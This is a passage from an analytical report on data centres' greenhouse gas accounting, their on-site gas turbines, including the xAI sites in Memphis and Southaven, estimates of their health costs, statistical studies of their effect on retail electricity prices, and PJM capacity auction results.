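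Most certificates also ignore the time of day. If the owner bought them from solar farms that generate for ten hours a day, the site would depend on other plants for the remaining fourteen. With hour-by-hour matching, the owner would have to report at least 14/24 of the 400,000 tonnes, or about 230,000. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* explains that Google began using hourly certificates in 2025, in line with a proposed change to the Protocol, but that few are available yet.

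### What the companies reported

The figures below cover emissions from purchased electricity only, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Alphabet's figures come from the accountants' review, Amazon's from the Ernst & Young report of the same title on Amazon, and Microsoft's from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Meta's are a year older and come from its *2025 Independent Accountants Review Report* (2025). An accountants' review is a much lighter check than a full examination.

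| Company | Period | Location-based | Market-based | Climate target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | 21.8 | 3.7 | Net zero by 2040 |
| Google | 2025 | 15.1 | 2.8 | Carbon-free energy at all hours by 2030 |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 12.0 | 2.7 | Carbon negative by 2030 |
| Meta | 2024 | 6.0 | 0.001 | Net zero in 2030, under review |

Together the four companies' electricity use produces about 55 million tonnes of emissions when counted by location and 9 million when counted by contract. Amazon's share includes warehouses and delivery vans, and the company does not publish a separate figure for its data centres.

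Microsoft's North American operations show the gap from the worked example in practice, with emissions of 6.27 million tonnes by location and 1,232 tonnes by contract. The company's worldwide market-based total also depends heavily on its purchasing policy. Until February 2025 it bought short-term certificates, including some from existing wind and solar plants. S&P Global (2026) notes that critics have long called this practice greenwashing, because the plants would have run anyway. After Microsoft stopped, its market-based electricity emissions rose from 0.26 to 2.71 million tonnes, while its location-based emissions rose by 21%. Most of the reported increase therefore came from ending purchases that had probably done little for the climate.

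Asia accounts for 15% of Google's location-based electricity emissions but two thirds of its market-based emissions, and Microsoft's figures have a similar pattern. Clean power contracts are probably harder to obtain there than in North America, where both companies can cover most of their electricity use with them.

Companies' total emissions, which include their supply chains, are rising even by the market-based method. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) gives the latest annual increases as 16% at Amazon, 18% at Google, 25% at Microsoft and 45% at Meta. Construction is a major cause. Microsoft's emissions from capital goods, a category that includes servers and buildings, grew from 6.3 to 9.0 million tonnes in a year. Google's operational emissions fell by 2% while its electricity use grew by 37%, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says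 Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. However, its supply chain emitted 15.9 million tonnes, more than five times as much as its operations.

The companies are far from meeting their 2030 targets. Microsoft's total was 62% higher in its 2025 financial year than in 2020. Meta reported 11.9 million tonnes for 2025 after subtracting its clean energy purchases, and 21.7 million before subtracting them (the location-based total). Clancy writes that Meta's supply chain emissions are more than double the 2021 level it had pledged not to exceed. Meta is re-evaluating its 2030 date, while the other three companies have left their pledges in place. Amazon has ten more years than the others, but McDonnell (2026) reports in *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* that its sustainability chief expects emissions to keep rising for years.

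The IEA projects that global data centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. The doubling implies about 175 million tonnes today, or 0.36 kg for each kWh that data centres used in 2025. The IEA expects their electricity use to double by 2030, five years before their emissions do. If use keeps growing after 2030, emissions per kilowatt-hour must fall for the projection to hold, and building many new gas plants would make that harder.

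### The plants that run because of a data centre

Neither accounting method measures how much emissions change when a data centre opens. That requires a comparison of the same grid with and without it:

marginal emissions = grid emissions with the data centre − grid emissions without it

Grid operators generally run the plants with the lowest running costs first. Wind, solar and nuclear plants already produce nearly all they can, so extra demand usually makes a gas or coal plant generate more. The data centre adds 400,000 tonnes a year if a gas plant that emits 0.4 kg per kWh supplies all of the 1 TWh, or a million tonnes if a coal plant that emits 1 kg per kWh does. This holds even on a grid where hydropower lowers the average to 0.1 kg per kWh and the location-based method would give 100,000 tonnes. In hours when the grid has more wind power than it can use, the extra demand may add almost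 no emissions.

Over several years, new demand also affects which plants exist. A utility may keep a coal plant open past its planned closing date, or build a gas plant that will run for decades. A data centre company may finance a wind farm that nobody else would have built. These decisions probably matter more than the hourly choice of which plants to run, but analysts can't observe the grid that would have existed without them. They have to model it, usually with the same market simulations they use to estimate prices.

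Meta's plans show how large the gap between the methods could become. The utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units in Louisiana, with a total capacity of more than 5,200 MW, to serve the company's data centres (Harder, 2026, *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*). If the units ran at 60% of capacity and emitted 0.37 kg per kWh, which is typical of an efficient gas plant, they would release about 10 million tonnes a year, compared with roughly 8 million tonnes from all Meta's purchased electricity in 2025 under the location-based method. The net increase in emissions would be smaller if the new units also replaced older, dirtier plants. Meta could still match the electricity with clean energy certificates and report almost none of these emissions under the market-based method.

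### Gas turbines beside the data centre

Some developers build gas turbines on their own sites rather than wait for a utility, which the IEA attributes to slow grid connections in the United States. Its satellite tracking indicates that about a fifth of these projects in the United States have started clearing land or building. Harder lists a 521 MW project under construction for Meta in Utah. A letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) concerns two more, of 400 MW in Ohio and up to 1 GW in Texas.

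The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own turbines needs 30–70% more capacity than its demand to ensure a reliable supply. For example, a data centre that draws 100 MW and uses 25 MW turbines needs four to carry the load, a fifth in case one fails and a sixth to cover for one being serviced, for a total of 150 MW. A large grid can manage with a reserve margin of about 15% because hundreds of plants and millions of customers share the spare capacity. If the 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas that the IEA expects by 2030 refers to turbine capacity, it would support only about 9 to 21 GW of load. Because turbines are in short supply, the IEA also doubts that on-site generation is necessarily the faster way to get power at large scale.

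The extra equipment raises costs, but the choice of turbine affects emissions more. Developers can get small turbines quickly, but most lack the steam stage that large plants use to generate more electricity from their exhaust heat, so they burn about 50% more gas per kilowatt-hour. Small turbines also release nitrogen oxides close to the ground and sometimes near homes, as do the diesel generators that some data centres run during heat waves.

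On-site gas also changes how a company accounts for its emissions. If the data centre's owner runs the turbines, their emissions fall under scope 1, and clean electricity certificates cannot cancel them. If another firm owns the turbines and sells the power, the emissions fall under scope 2, where the data centre's owner may be able to use certificates.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, before the grid could supply all the power it wanted. It brought in gas turbines on trailers and relied on an exemption for temporary equipment instead of an air permit. From aerial photographs, the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 MW.

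Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data and found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near the Memphis site were 79% higher than before it opened. But peak levels depend on the weather, and the area has other industrial sources of pollution. Brief tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone, which forms downwind from nitrogen oxides.

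xAI then built a second data centre, Colossus 2, and powers it from a plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued, alleging that the company had unlawfully installed and run dozens of gas turbines there (Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*). Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged pollution as over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen, each year. Totals like these usually come from multiplying a turbine's rated emissions by its assumed running hours, so they describe what a plant could release and may exceed what it does release.

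The NAACP could sue because the Clean Air Act allows private groups to enforce it. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls such suits an "essential backstop" for communities when regulators fail to act. DiGangi's *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side and the Defense Department described the data centre as critical to national security.

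The Justice Department also claimed the power to end the suit. Judge Debra Brown let the department take part but rejected that claim, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). By 24 October the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it could end the case (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

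On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) gives her reasons, including that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. This could matter beyond Southaven, because developers elsewhere may also hope to avoid permits for turbines that arrive on wheels. The suit can now proceed, but the court has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

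### Estimates of damage to health

The number of people who fall ill from a ton of pollution depends on the wind, the other pollution in the air and how many people breathe it. Researchers therefore use emissions to estimate the concentration of pollutants in each area, then estimate the additional deaths and illnesses, and finally assign these a value in dollars.

*The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that air pollution attributed to American data centres could impose health costs of more than $20 billion a year by the end of the decade. The pollution comes mainly from the power plants that supply the data centres, but the study also considered backup generators and chip manufacturing. It used COBRA, a screening tool from the US Environmental Protection Agency, to estimate health costs from the emissions.

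The result depends on several assumptions. The study assigns power plants to data centres according to the electricity supplied in each region, much as the location-based method does, so it may attribute too much or too little pollution to new demand. A new data centre does far less damage to health if it mainly makes gas plants run harder than if it delays the closure of a coal plant, because coal plants also emit sulphur dioxide. COBRA uses fixed ratios to estimate how pollution spreads between counties, so it is better suited to national totals than to the streets beside a turbine site. Most of the dollar cost comes from premature deaths, each valued at more than $10 million. The $20 billion estimate also depends on a high forecast of electricity use. The study is good evidence that the damage is probably in the billions of dollars, but much weaker evidence of the damage in any one town.

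### Clean power that data centres pay for

The companies reply that their purchases add new clean power to the grid. Amazon counts 712 projects with a capacity of 42 GW, and Google signed agreements for more than 12 GW of new clean energy in 2025 alone (Brandt, 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). Meta has contracted over 30 GW, and Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) gives 34 GW across 24 countries. A long contract with a reliable buyer helps a wind or solar developer borrow money, so the companies probably helped many of these projects go ahead.

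Amazon estimates that its projects will avoid 48 million tonnes of emissions a year once all are running, more than twice its location-based electricity emissions. It also says they could power 13 million American homes, which at 29 kWh per home per day is about 138 TWh a year. The estimate therefore works out to about 0.35 kg avoided per kilowatt-hour. That is reasonable if the projects replace power from an ordinary mix of plants, but the total includes all the emissions avoided by any project that someone else would have built anyway.

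The weak point in the companies' case is how often that happens. Clancy reports that long queues for permits and grid connections have stalled clean energy projects. Where these queues limit construction, a technology company's contract may only buy wind power that another customer would have bought. The case is stronger for geothermal and new nuclear plants, because few other buyers are willing to pay their higher price.

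Meta's data centres are already drawing power, but less than half of the company's contracted capacity is generating electricity so far. *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026) quotes Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, as saying that the company's AI construction was "accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing". Google has not ruled out using natural gas for new data centres in the short term.

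## Statistical studies of retail electricity prices

A data centre can change the electricity bill of every household its utility serves. Bills may rise to pay for new plants and lines, or fall because a large new customer shares costs that the others already pay. Economists have compared the prices customers paid to find out which has happened. Those who compare states have mostly found lower prices where demand or data centres grew, while those who compare counties have found higher prices.

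### What a rate pays for

EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices* explains that prices cover the cost of building, financing, maintaining and running power plants and the grid, plus a return for shareholders at some utilities. Much of this cost is fixed. A power line, for example, costs about the same per year whether it is half empty or full. Running costs, mainly fuel, rise with each kilowatt-hour.

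*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how regulators turn these costs into rates. The utility adds up everything it may recover in a year. It divides the total among households, businesses and industry according to each group's energy use, contribution to peak load and number of customers, then sets charges that will raise each group's share. The total includes the approved costs of power plants in states where the utility owns them, while in other states the utility buys power on a wholesale market and passes the price on.

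Because fixed costs have to come from whatever the utility sells, the rate depends on sales. Suppose a utility has $1 billion of fixed costs a year and sells 10 TWh:

$1 billion ÷ 10 billion kWh = 10 cents per kWh

A data centre that adds 2 TWh of annual demand would bring in $200 million a year at 10 cents per kWh. The rate falls if the new plants and lines cost less than that each year and rises if they cost more.

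| New fixed costs a year | Total fixed costs | Fixed costs per kWh | Change in a household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 billion | 8.3 cents | −$176 |
| $100 million | $1.1 billion | 9.2 cents | −$88 |
| $200 million | $1.2 billion | 10.0 cents | None |
| $300 million | $1.3 billion | 10.8 cents | +$88 |

The last column assumes a household that uses 29 kWh a day and a single rate for everyone. Large customers usually pay less, so a household's rate can rise while the average falls. If the data centre in the $100 million case paid only 4 cents per kWh towards fixed costs, it would contribute $80 million, and the other customers would have to cover $1.02 billion, or 10.2 cents per kWh. Their rate falls only if the data centre pays more than 5 cents per kWh, the cost of serving it.

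An equal rate doesn't guarantee a fair result either. In the $300 million case, a data centre that paid the same 10.8 cents as everyone else would contribute $217 million and leave other customers with $83 million of the costs it caused. Special tariffs for large customers are meant to prevent this.

Extra demand lowers the average price of electricity as long as an extra kilowatt-hour, including running costs and any new power plants, costs less to supply than the average one sells for. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) argue in the EPRI study *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that this condition has held nearly everywhere in the United States. Their example uses prices from 2014 to 2016, when wholesale power in the Northeast cost about 4 cents per kWh and the average American customer paid 12. A new gas plant adds about 2 cents of fixed costs per kWh, or 3.7 cents after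 a 60% increase for the current turbine shortage and a 15% reserve margin. An extra kilowatt-hour would then cost 7.7 cents, and 10% more demand would lower the average price from 12 cents to about 11.6.

The example's weak point is its assumption that the price of everyone else's electricity stays the same. Where utilities buy from a market, new demand can raise the price of every kilowatt-hour they buy. An increase of 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in the wholesale price, about a tenth, would cancel the saving. Watten and colleagues acknowledge this effect in a footnote. It is the main reason why a region short of power plants could see the opposite result.

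### States where demand grew

In *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025), researchers at Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, compared prices and demand in American states from 2019 to 2024. Inflation-adjusted prices fell by more than 1 cent per kWh in the states where demand grew fastest, and often rose where demand shrank. This matches the arithmetic above, because most of the growth in costs came from repairing and replacing old wires, which a utility has to do whether or not its sales grow.

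Ryan Wiser of Berkeley Lab cites North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska as states where load grew substantially while inflation-adjusted prices fell. The utilities that grew fastest generally had the largest price reductions. All three states also had plenty of cheap energy to supply the new customers.

The benefit was less clear for households than for businesses. The researchers found a strong link between growth and lower prices for all customers together, but the link for residential prices alone was smaller and not statistically significant, according to the American Public Power Association. Commercial customers accounted for most of the growth, and the usual ways of dividing costs tended to favour them.

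The comparison can't show that growth caused the lower prices. Companies look for cheap power when they choose a site, so demand may have grown in some states because prices there were low and likely to stay low. High prices can also drive customers away or make them use less. Some prices rose for unrelated reasons, as in California, where they increased by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs. California added few data centres relative to its size, so including it strengthens the correlation between growth and lower prices but provides no evidence about how data centres affect prices.

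A simple comparison could also overstate how much data centres raise retail prices. Developers want a quick connection, and Watten and colleagues suggest that the utilities able to offer one may be those that have spent heavily on spare capacity and charge more as a result.

### A highway plan from 1947

To get around this problem, Watten and colleagues used what economists call an instrument, a factor that influenced which states data centres went to but had nothing to do with electricity prices. Their instrument was the length of interstate highway that federal planners mapped out in each state in 1947. Much of the country's fibre-optic cable runs beside the interstates, and data centres need fast connections, so states with more planned highway tended to attract more data centres.

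Watten and colleagues first used highway length to predict the data centre capacity that each of the 48 contiguous states added from 2015 to 2024, allowing for population, economy, region and household electricity sales. They then tested whether states with more predicted capacity had lower household rates. The prediction includes only the growth that the old highway plan can explain, so in principle companies' judgements about future power prices do not affect it.

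They estimate that doubling a state's data centre capacity lowered household rates by 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 12.1%. They also estimate that data centre growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered rates for the average customer by 6%.

Both figures look too high on the study's own numbers. The regression measures capacity on a logarithmic scale, and 3.5% is the fall for one unit. A doubling is 0.69 of a unit, so it corresponds to a fall of about 2.4%. The 6% comes from multiplying 3.5% by 1.6 units of growth, but the effect was half as large when Watten and colleagues used only the years 2019 to 2024, which would make the fall about 2.7%. On a bill of $1,600 a year, that would save $43 rather than $96.

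Even the smaller figure depends heavily on the highway plan. Ordinary regressions on the same data without it gave a fall of between 0.1% and 1% per unit. Over the full period, highway length was a rather weak predictor of where data centres went, though Watten and colleagues calculated their confidence interval with a method designed for weak instruments. Because the plan never changes, they also had to compare different states within a region instead of following one state through time. A state with a lot of highway for its population is probably large and thinly settled. It may have cheap land for wind farms and long power lines to maintain, either of which could affect its rates.

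Watten and colleagues found no effect when they looked at changes from one year to the next. They attribute this to savings taking years to reach customers, which is plausible because regulators revise rates slowly. But the same pattern would appear if states differed in lasting ways unrelated to data centres. The study is therefore good evidence that data centres did not raise household rates much in the states that hosted them up to 2024, but weaker evidence that they lowered rates.

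Watten and colleagues found larger savings for households than for commercial and industrial customers, whereas the earlier Berkeley Lab study found the clearest savings for businesses. The two studies' average results are consistent, but their findings on who benefited differ, which leaves the question of fairness open.

Watten and colleagues warn that "future supply constraints could reverse the effect". They point to shortages of gas turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects. These raise the cost of new supply, in some cases possibly above that of existing supply. Rates could also rise if expected demand fails to arrive, because a utility that had built for it would have to recover the cost from fewer kilowatt-hours. Watten and colleagues suggest delaying connections while equipment is scarce, or charging data centres the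 inflated part of the cost of new supply.

### Counties after their first data centre

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech used staggered difference-in-differences. Counties got their first data centres in different years, and the researchers compared price changes in each county afterwards with those in similar counties without data centres over the same period. If prices rose by 20% in the first group and 15% in the second, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points. Subtracting the second group's increase removes the effect of whatever raised prices everywhere, such as inflation or expensive gas.

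*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) estimates that retail electricity prices rise by about 5% once a data centre is operating, which adds $80 to a $1,600 annual bill. Yue and Zeng could measure this only in counties where the utility's territory was local enough, because most territories span several counties and a price change would also affect the comparison group. They call the figure "not universal" and describe it as harder to pin down than their results on jobs and wages.

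The usable counties are probably unusual, because a utility that serves a small area is often small itself. A single large data centre can use as much power as 80,000 homes, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, so a small utility may immediately need a new substation or expensive extra power. A large utility could supply the same load with equipment it already has. The 5% estimate may therefore be fair for these counties but far too high for customers of a large utility.

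Another difficulty is that companies don't choose counties for data centres at random. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, object that studies of entry, including that of Yue and Zeng, may attribute to a data centre the effects of the advantages that attracted it. Prices in a county with good infrastructure and fast growth might have risen anyway.

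Alvarez and colleagues used a different instrument for the years 1995 to 2020. They combined each county's distance from long-haul fibre and its share of the urban, college-educated population in 1980 with the growth of the data centre industry abroad. Worldwide growth should have brought more data centres to counties already well placed for them, whatever the local power prices. They too found higher electricity prices where data centres grew. In a later version of the paper, they used a new instrument and again found price increases, which emerged some years after the expansion began.

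However, when Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect on electricity prices shrank to almost nothing and lost statistical significance. The increase in the main result may therefore reflect differences between states, such as their regulations or mix of power plants. But the within-state comparison may hide a real effect, because one utility often charges the same rates in counties with and without data centres. The size of the increase is also unclear. The paper reports the average county's price rise over 25 years as 3.8%, which is implausibly low and looks more like 3.8 cents per kWh.

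### Local increases and lower averages

The state and county results can both be right. A new data centre might raise prices for a small utility that has to expand quickly, while a state's large utilities spread their costs over more sales. Because large utilities serve most people, the state's average price could fall even if some towns paid more.

Timing may explain part of the difference. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), a study of American counties from 2010 to 2024, found that investment in power plants responded about three years after the first data centre opened. Until then the new load competes for existing supply, which should raise prices, and the savings from cheaper plants would come later. But counties are a poor unit for measuring this response, because a plant that serves a data centre may be several counties away.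 The later price increases that Alvarez and colleagues found also fit poorly with an early rise that fades.

Comparisons between places miss any cost that spreads beyond the place being studied. Data centres in Virginia can raise prices in other PJM states with hardly any data centres, because the states share one wholesale market. If those neighbours' rates rise faster than Virginia's, a comparison of states will make data centres seem to add little to anyone's bill. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighbouring states and found a small increase that was not statistically significant. The instrument had almost no predictive power in that test, so the test could not have ruled out a substantial effect. In a shorter brief, they nevertheless report no evidence of cross-border impacts, which is accurate but could be mistaken for evidence that there are none.

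Comparisons between states or counties also cannot detect effects that raise prices nationally. If data centres make gas turbines or transformers more expensive, for example, every utility pays more.

Beer and colleagues, who work for the consultancy E3, reviewed 11 quantitative studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidised data centres. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review and saw it before publication. Some of the evidence was E3's own earlier work, including a study for Virginia's legislature and one of Amazon sites, which on average brought in $3.4 million more than they cost to serve. However, Beer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies rely on correlation and that the risk of cost shifting "is not absent".

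EPRI gets much of its funding from electric utilities, which gain from higher sales, while the US Department of Energy paid for the Berkeley Lab work. The two studies still reach similar conclusions, so whether a study uses state or county data seems to explain the disagreement among studies better than who funded it. Funding matters more for how each group presents its findings. EPRI states flatly in its brief that the evidence does not support the fear of higher household bills, but its data cannot justify so strong a conclusion about the years ahead.

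The most serious limitation of this research is the age of its data. In the EPRI sample, companies added 21.3 GW of data centre capacity over ten years, and never more than 6.2 GW in one year. Smith and colleagues' central forecast is for additions of 17.4 GW a year until 2030, though it counts grid connections rather than computing capacity. The prices in the sample come from a period when many grids had spare capacity and customers had not yet begun to pay for much of the equipment now under construction. Applying the result to the next five years means assuming that utilities can build several times faster without paying much more.

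### Prices in 2025 and 2026

National electricity prices closely tracked inflation from 2013 to 2023, according to the EIA. The 2026 edition of Berkeley Lab's state study found that the average price rose 2.6% faster than inflation in 2025, Utility Dive reports. After inflation, the 2025 price was 3% above that of 2019, so nearly all of the increase since 2019 came in 2025. Berkeley Lab's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) updated the data again in July and includes a section on the varied effects of demand growth.

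Storrow (2026), in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, describes 2025 as a possible turning point, because new demand is arriving when turbines, transformers and switchgear cost more. Watten and colleagues warned about this reversal, but one year of national averages can't establish its cause. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, attributes the rise in prices to several factors that differ by region, not to demand growth alone. Beer and colleagues list inflation, gas prices, storm and wildfire protection, and the replacement of old equipment as factors.

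The clearest regional evidence of rising prices comes from PJM, where Wiser's map shows that average retail prices rose between July 2024 and July 2025 by as much as 19% in one state and by 10–15% in several others. The increases followed a jump in what utilities pay to reserve power plants for peak times, and states where utilities own their plants had some protection. Wiser's presentation, subtitled "It could go either way", begins with evidence that demand growth had lowered prices. The two findings don't contradict each other because they cover different periods and regions.

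Residential rates have also risen faster than business rates. Before adjusting for inflation, they rose 33% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones. This is consistent with households paying some of the cost of serving new large customers, but it could have happened without data centres, because utilities now spend more on local distribution than on transmission or generation, and households depend on local lines more than factories and data centres that connect at high voltage do.

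Full-year figures for 2026 will not appear until 2027. In May 2025 the EIA expected electricity prices to keep outpacing inflation through 2026, and fuel costs have since become a larger concern. Data centres accounted for about 2% of American gas consumption in 2024, including the gas that power plants burned to supply them. Watten and colleagues argued that this could hardly affect the gas price, because exports tie the American market to a much larger world market. But they note that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has pushed American export terminals to their limit. Because exports cannot rise further, the domestic gas price depends more on domestic demand, including demand from data centres.

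## Simulations of wholesale electricity markets

Simulations compare the same market with and without data centres, whereas the retail studies compare places that have many data centres with places that have few. The largest simulated effects are in PJM's capacity auctions, where the price rose in one year from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day (one megawatt of capacity kept available for one day).

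### How a capacity auction works

In a capacity auction, PJM pays power plants to be available at peak times, whether or not they end up running. It holds one auction for each delivery year, which starts on 1 June. It normally does this three years ahead, but it held the latest, for 2028/29, only 23 months ahead. The auction works like this:

1. PJM forecasts the year's peak load and adds a reserve margin, now 20%.
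2. Plant owners offer their capacity, each at the lowest price they would accept. PJM counts a plant only for the output it can rely on when the grid is under strain. PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Results* (2025) put the average at 77% of full power. Customers who promise to cut their use on request can offer that too.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and stops when the next megawatt costs more than it is willing to pay. A demand curve sets that limit in advance, and the limit rises as the total falls further below the target.
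4. Every accepted plant receives the same price per megawatt for each day of the year.
5. PJM bills utilities and other retail suppliers according to their customers' share of peak load, and they pass the cost on.

When owners cannot add plants in time, a small rise in demand can multiply the price. Suppose that all the plants in a region can supply 107 GW, and that the demand curve sets the price at $50 for every gigawatt by which supply falls below 108 GW:

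$50 × (108 − 107) = $50 per megawatt-day

If data centres add 5 GW to the peak, the whole curve moves up by 5 GW:

$50 × (113 − 107) = $300 per megawatt-day

Demand grows by about 5% and the price rises sixfold. The yearly bill increases from $2.0 billion to $11.7 billion, although the same plants provide the same service. If owners could have added 4 GW cheaply, the price would have reached only $100.

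PJM's real supply is about as rigid as in this example. PJM accepted 138,318 of the 139,595 MW offered in July 2026, according to its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), and most of the rest was wind power that owners could promise only for the winter. When PJM re-ran the auction without its price cap, the price rose from $325 to $554.72, but PJM bought only 77 MW more. The re-run used the offers owners had already made, so it can't show how many plants a higher price would attract over several years.

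Few new plants are on the way. New plants and upgrades made up 525 MW of the latest auction, less than 0.4% of the total. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), from New Jersey's utility regulator, attributes the shortage to slow permits, a lack of sites and strained supply chains. Investors also hesitate because nobody knows how much data centre load will appear or how PJM will change its rules.

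### From $28.92 to $325

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total charges ($ billion) | Reserve margin obtained | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 2.2 | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 14.7 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 16.1 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 16.4 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 16.4 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The last three prices were all at a cap. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to FERC in December 2024 that PJM's maximum price was unreasonable, and PJM agreed to a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 for two auctions. In February 2026 its board extended both limits for another two auctions, S&P Global reports. With the price at the cap, the reserve margin is the better sign of scarcity. In the latest auction PJM fell 6,831 MW short of the 156,013 MW it required. PJM says this means slimmer reserves and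 more risk, but not necessarily that it will fail to serve its customers.

Nearly all the money goes to plants that already exist. At $325, the 525 MW of new plants and upgrades will earn about $62 million of the $16.4 billion. The power producers Constellation, Vistra and Talen will together receive about $4.7 billion, according to figures in Utility Dive. These payments help if they persuade owners to keep old plants open, but the cap was meant to limit what customers pay while new plants are scarce.

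### Re-running the auctions without data centres

PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has re-run each of these auctions to estimate how much data centres added to the cost. It takes their load out of the peak forecast, matches the same offers to the smaller demand, and subtracts the new total from what PJM charged. Its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) gives the results for the first three auctions below, and its president, Joseph Bowring, gave the fourth result to Utility Dive.

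| Delivery year | Total charges ($ billion) | Added by data centres | Remainder | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 38% |
| All four | 63.6 | 29.4 | 34.2 | 46% |

The share falls from year to year, even though forecast data centre load more than doubled, from 7,927 MW for 2025/26 to 17,071 MW for 2027/28, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). This is mostly because the cap has held actual charges almost flat, while the charges without data centres kept rising.

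PJM estimates that the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap. The $10.1 billion not attributed to data centres would hardly change, because it corresponds to a price of around $200, well below the cap. By the monitor's method, data centres would therefore have added nearly $20 billion instead of $6.3 billion. The cap saved other customers a great deal, but it also makes data centres' effect on costs look smaller than it is.

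The remaining price of $200 is still about seven times the 2024/25 price, so even by the monitor's own figures data centres cannot explain the whole increase. The trade publication RTO Insider reports that the monitor accepts supply would eventually have become tight without data centres, though more slowly.

### Paying for data centres that do not exist yet

About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction came from sites not yet built, Utility Dive reports. Over three auctions, forecast growth in data centre load accounted for $21.3 billion of the $47.2 billion total cost. Some of this cost is unavoidable because PJM has to buy capacity before customers need it. But many of the requests behind the forecast may never become load, and customers pay for the capacity either way.

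PJM can partly remedy this through smaller auctions held as the delivery year approaches, in which it can sell back capacity it no longer needs. It plans one for 2027/28 in February 2027. However, it bought 6,517 MW less than its requirement for that year, so the requirement would have to fall by more than this shortfall before PJM had any capacity to sell back.

Consumer advocates and the monitor want PJM to postpone its next main auction, planned for December 2026, until it has removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). PJM has also asked FERC to approve a separate purchase of new capacity (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026).

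### What else raised the price

The monitor's simulation cannot determine who is responsible for the shortage. In a tight market, removing any 17 GW of demand would lower the price by the same amount, whether it belonged to data centres, factories or air conditioners. Blaming data centres is a choice that depends on the judgement that the newest load caused the shortage. That judgement has good support, since PJM (2025) attributes nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 MW rise in its peak forecast for 2027/28 to data centres.

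Other re-runs show how much such estimates can overlap. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) changed a set of market rules but kept the data centres' demand, and found that PJM's rules had raised the charges for 2025/26 by 108%, or $7.6 billion. The monitor's later re-run of the same auction, the seventh in a series according to the American Public Power Association, attributed $9.3 billion to data centres. The two figures add up to about $17 billion, more than the $14.7 billion PJM charged, because either change alone would have eased supply constraints enough to lower the price sharply. Each figure therefore estimates what one change would have saved rather than a share of the total charge.

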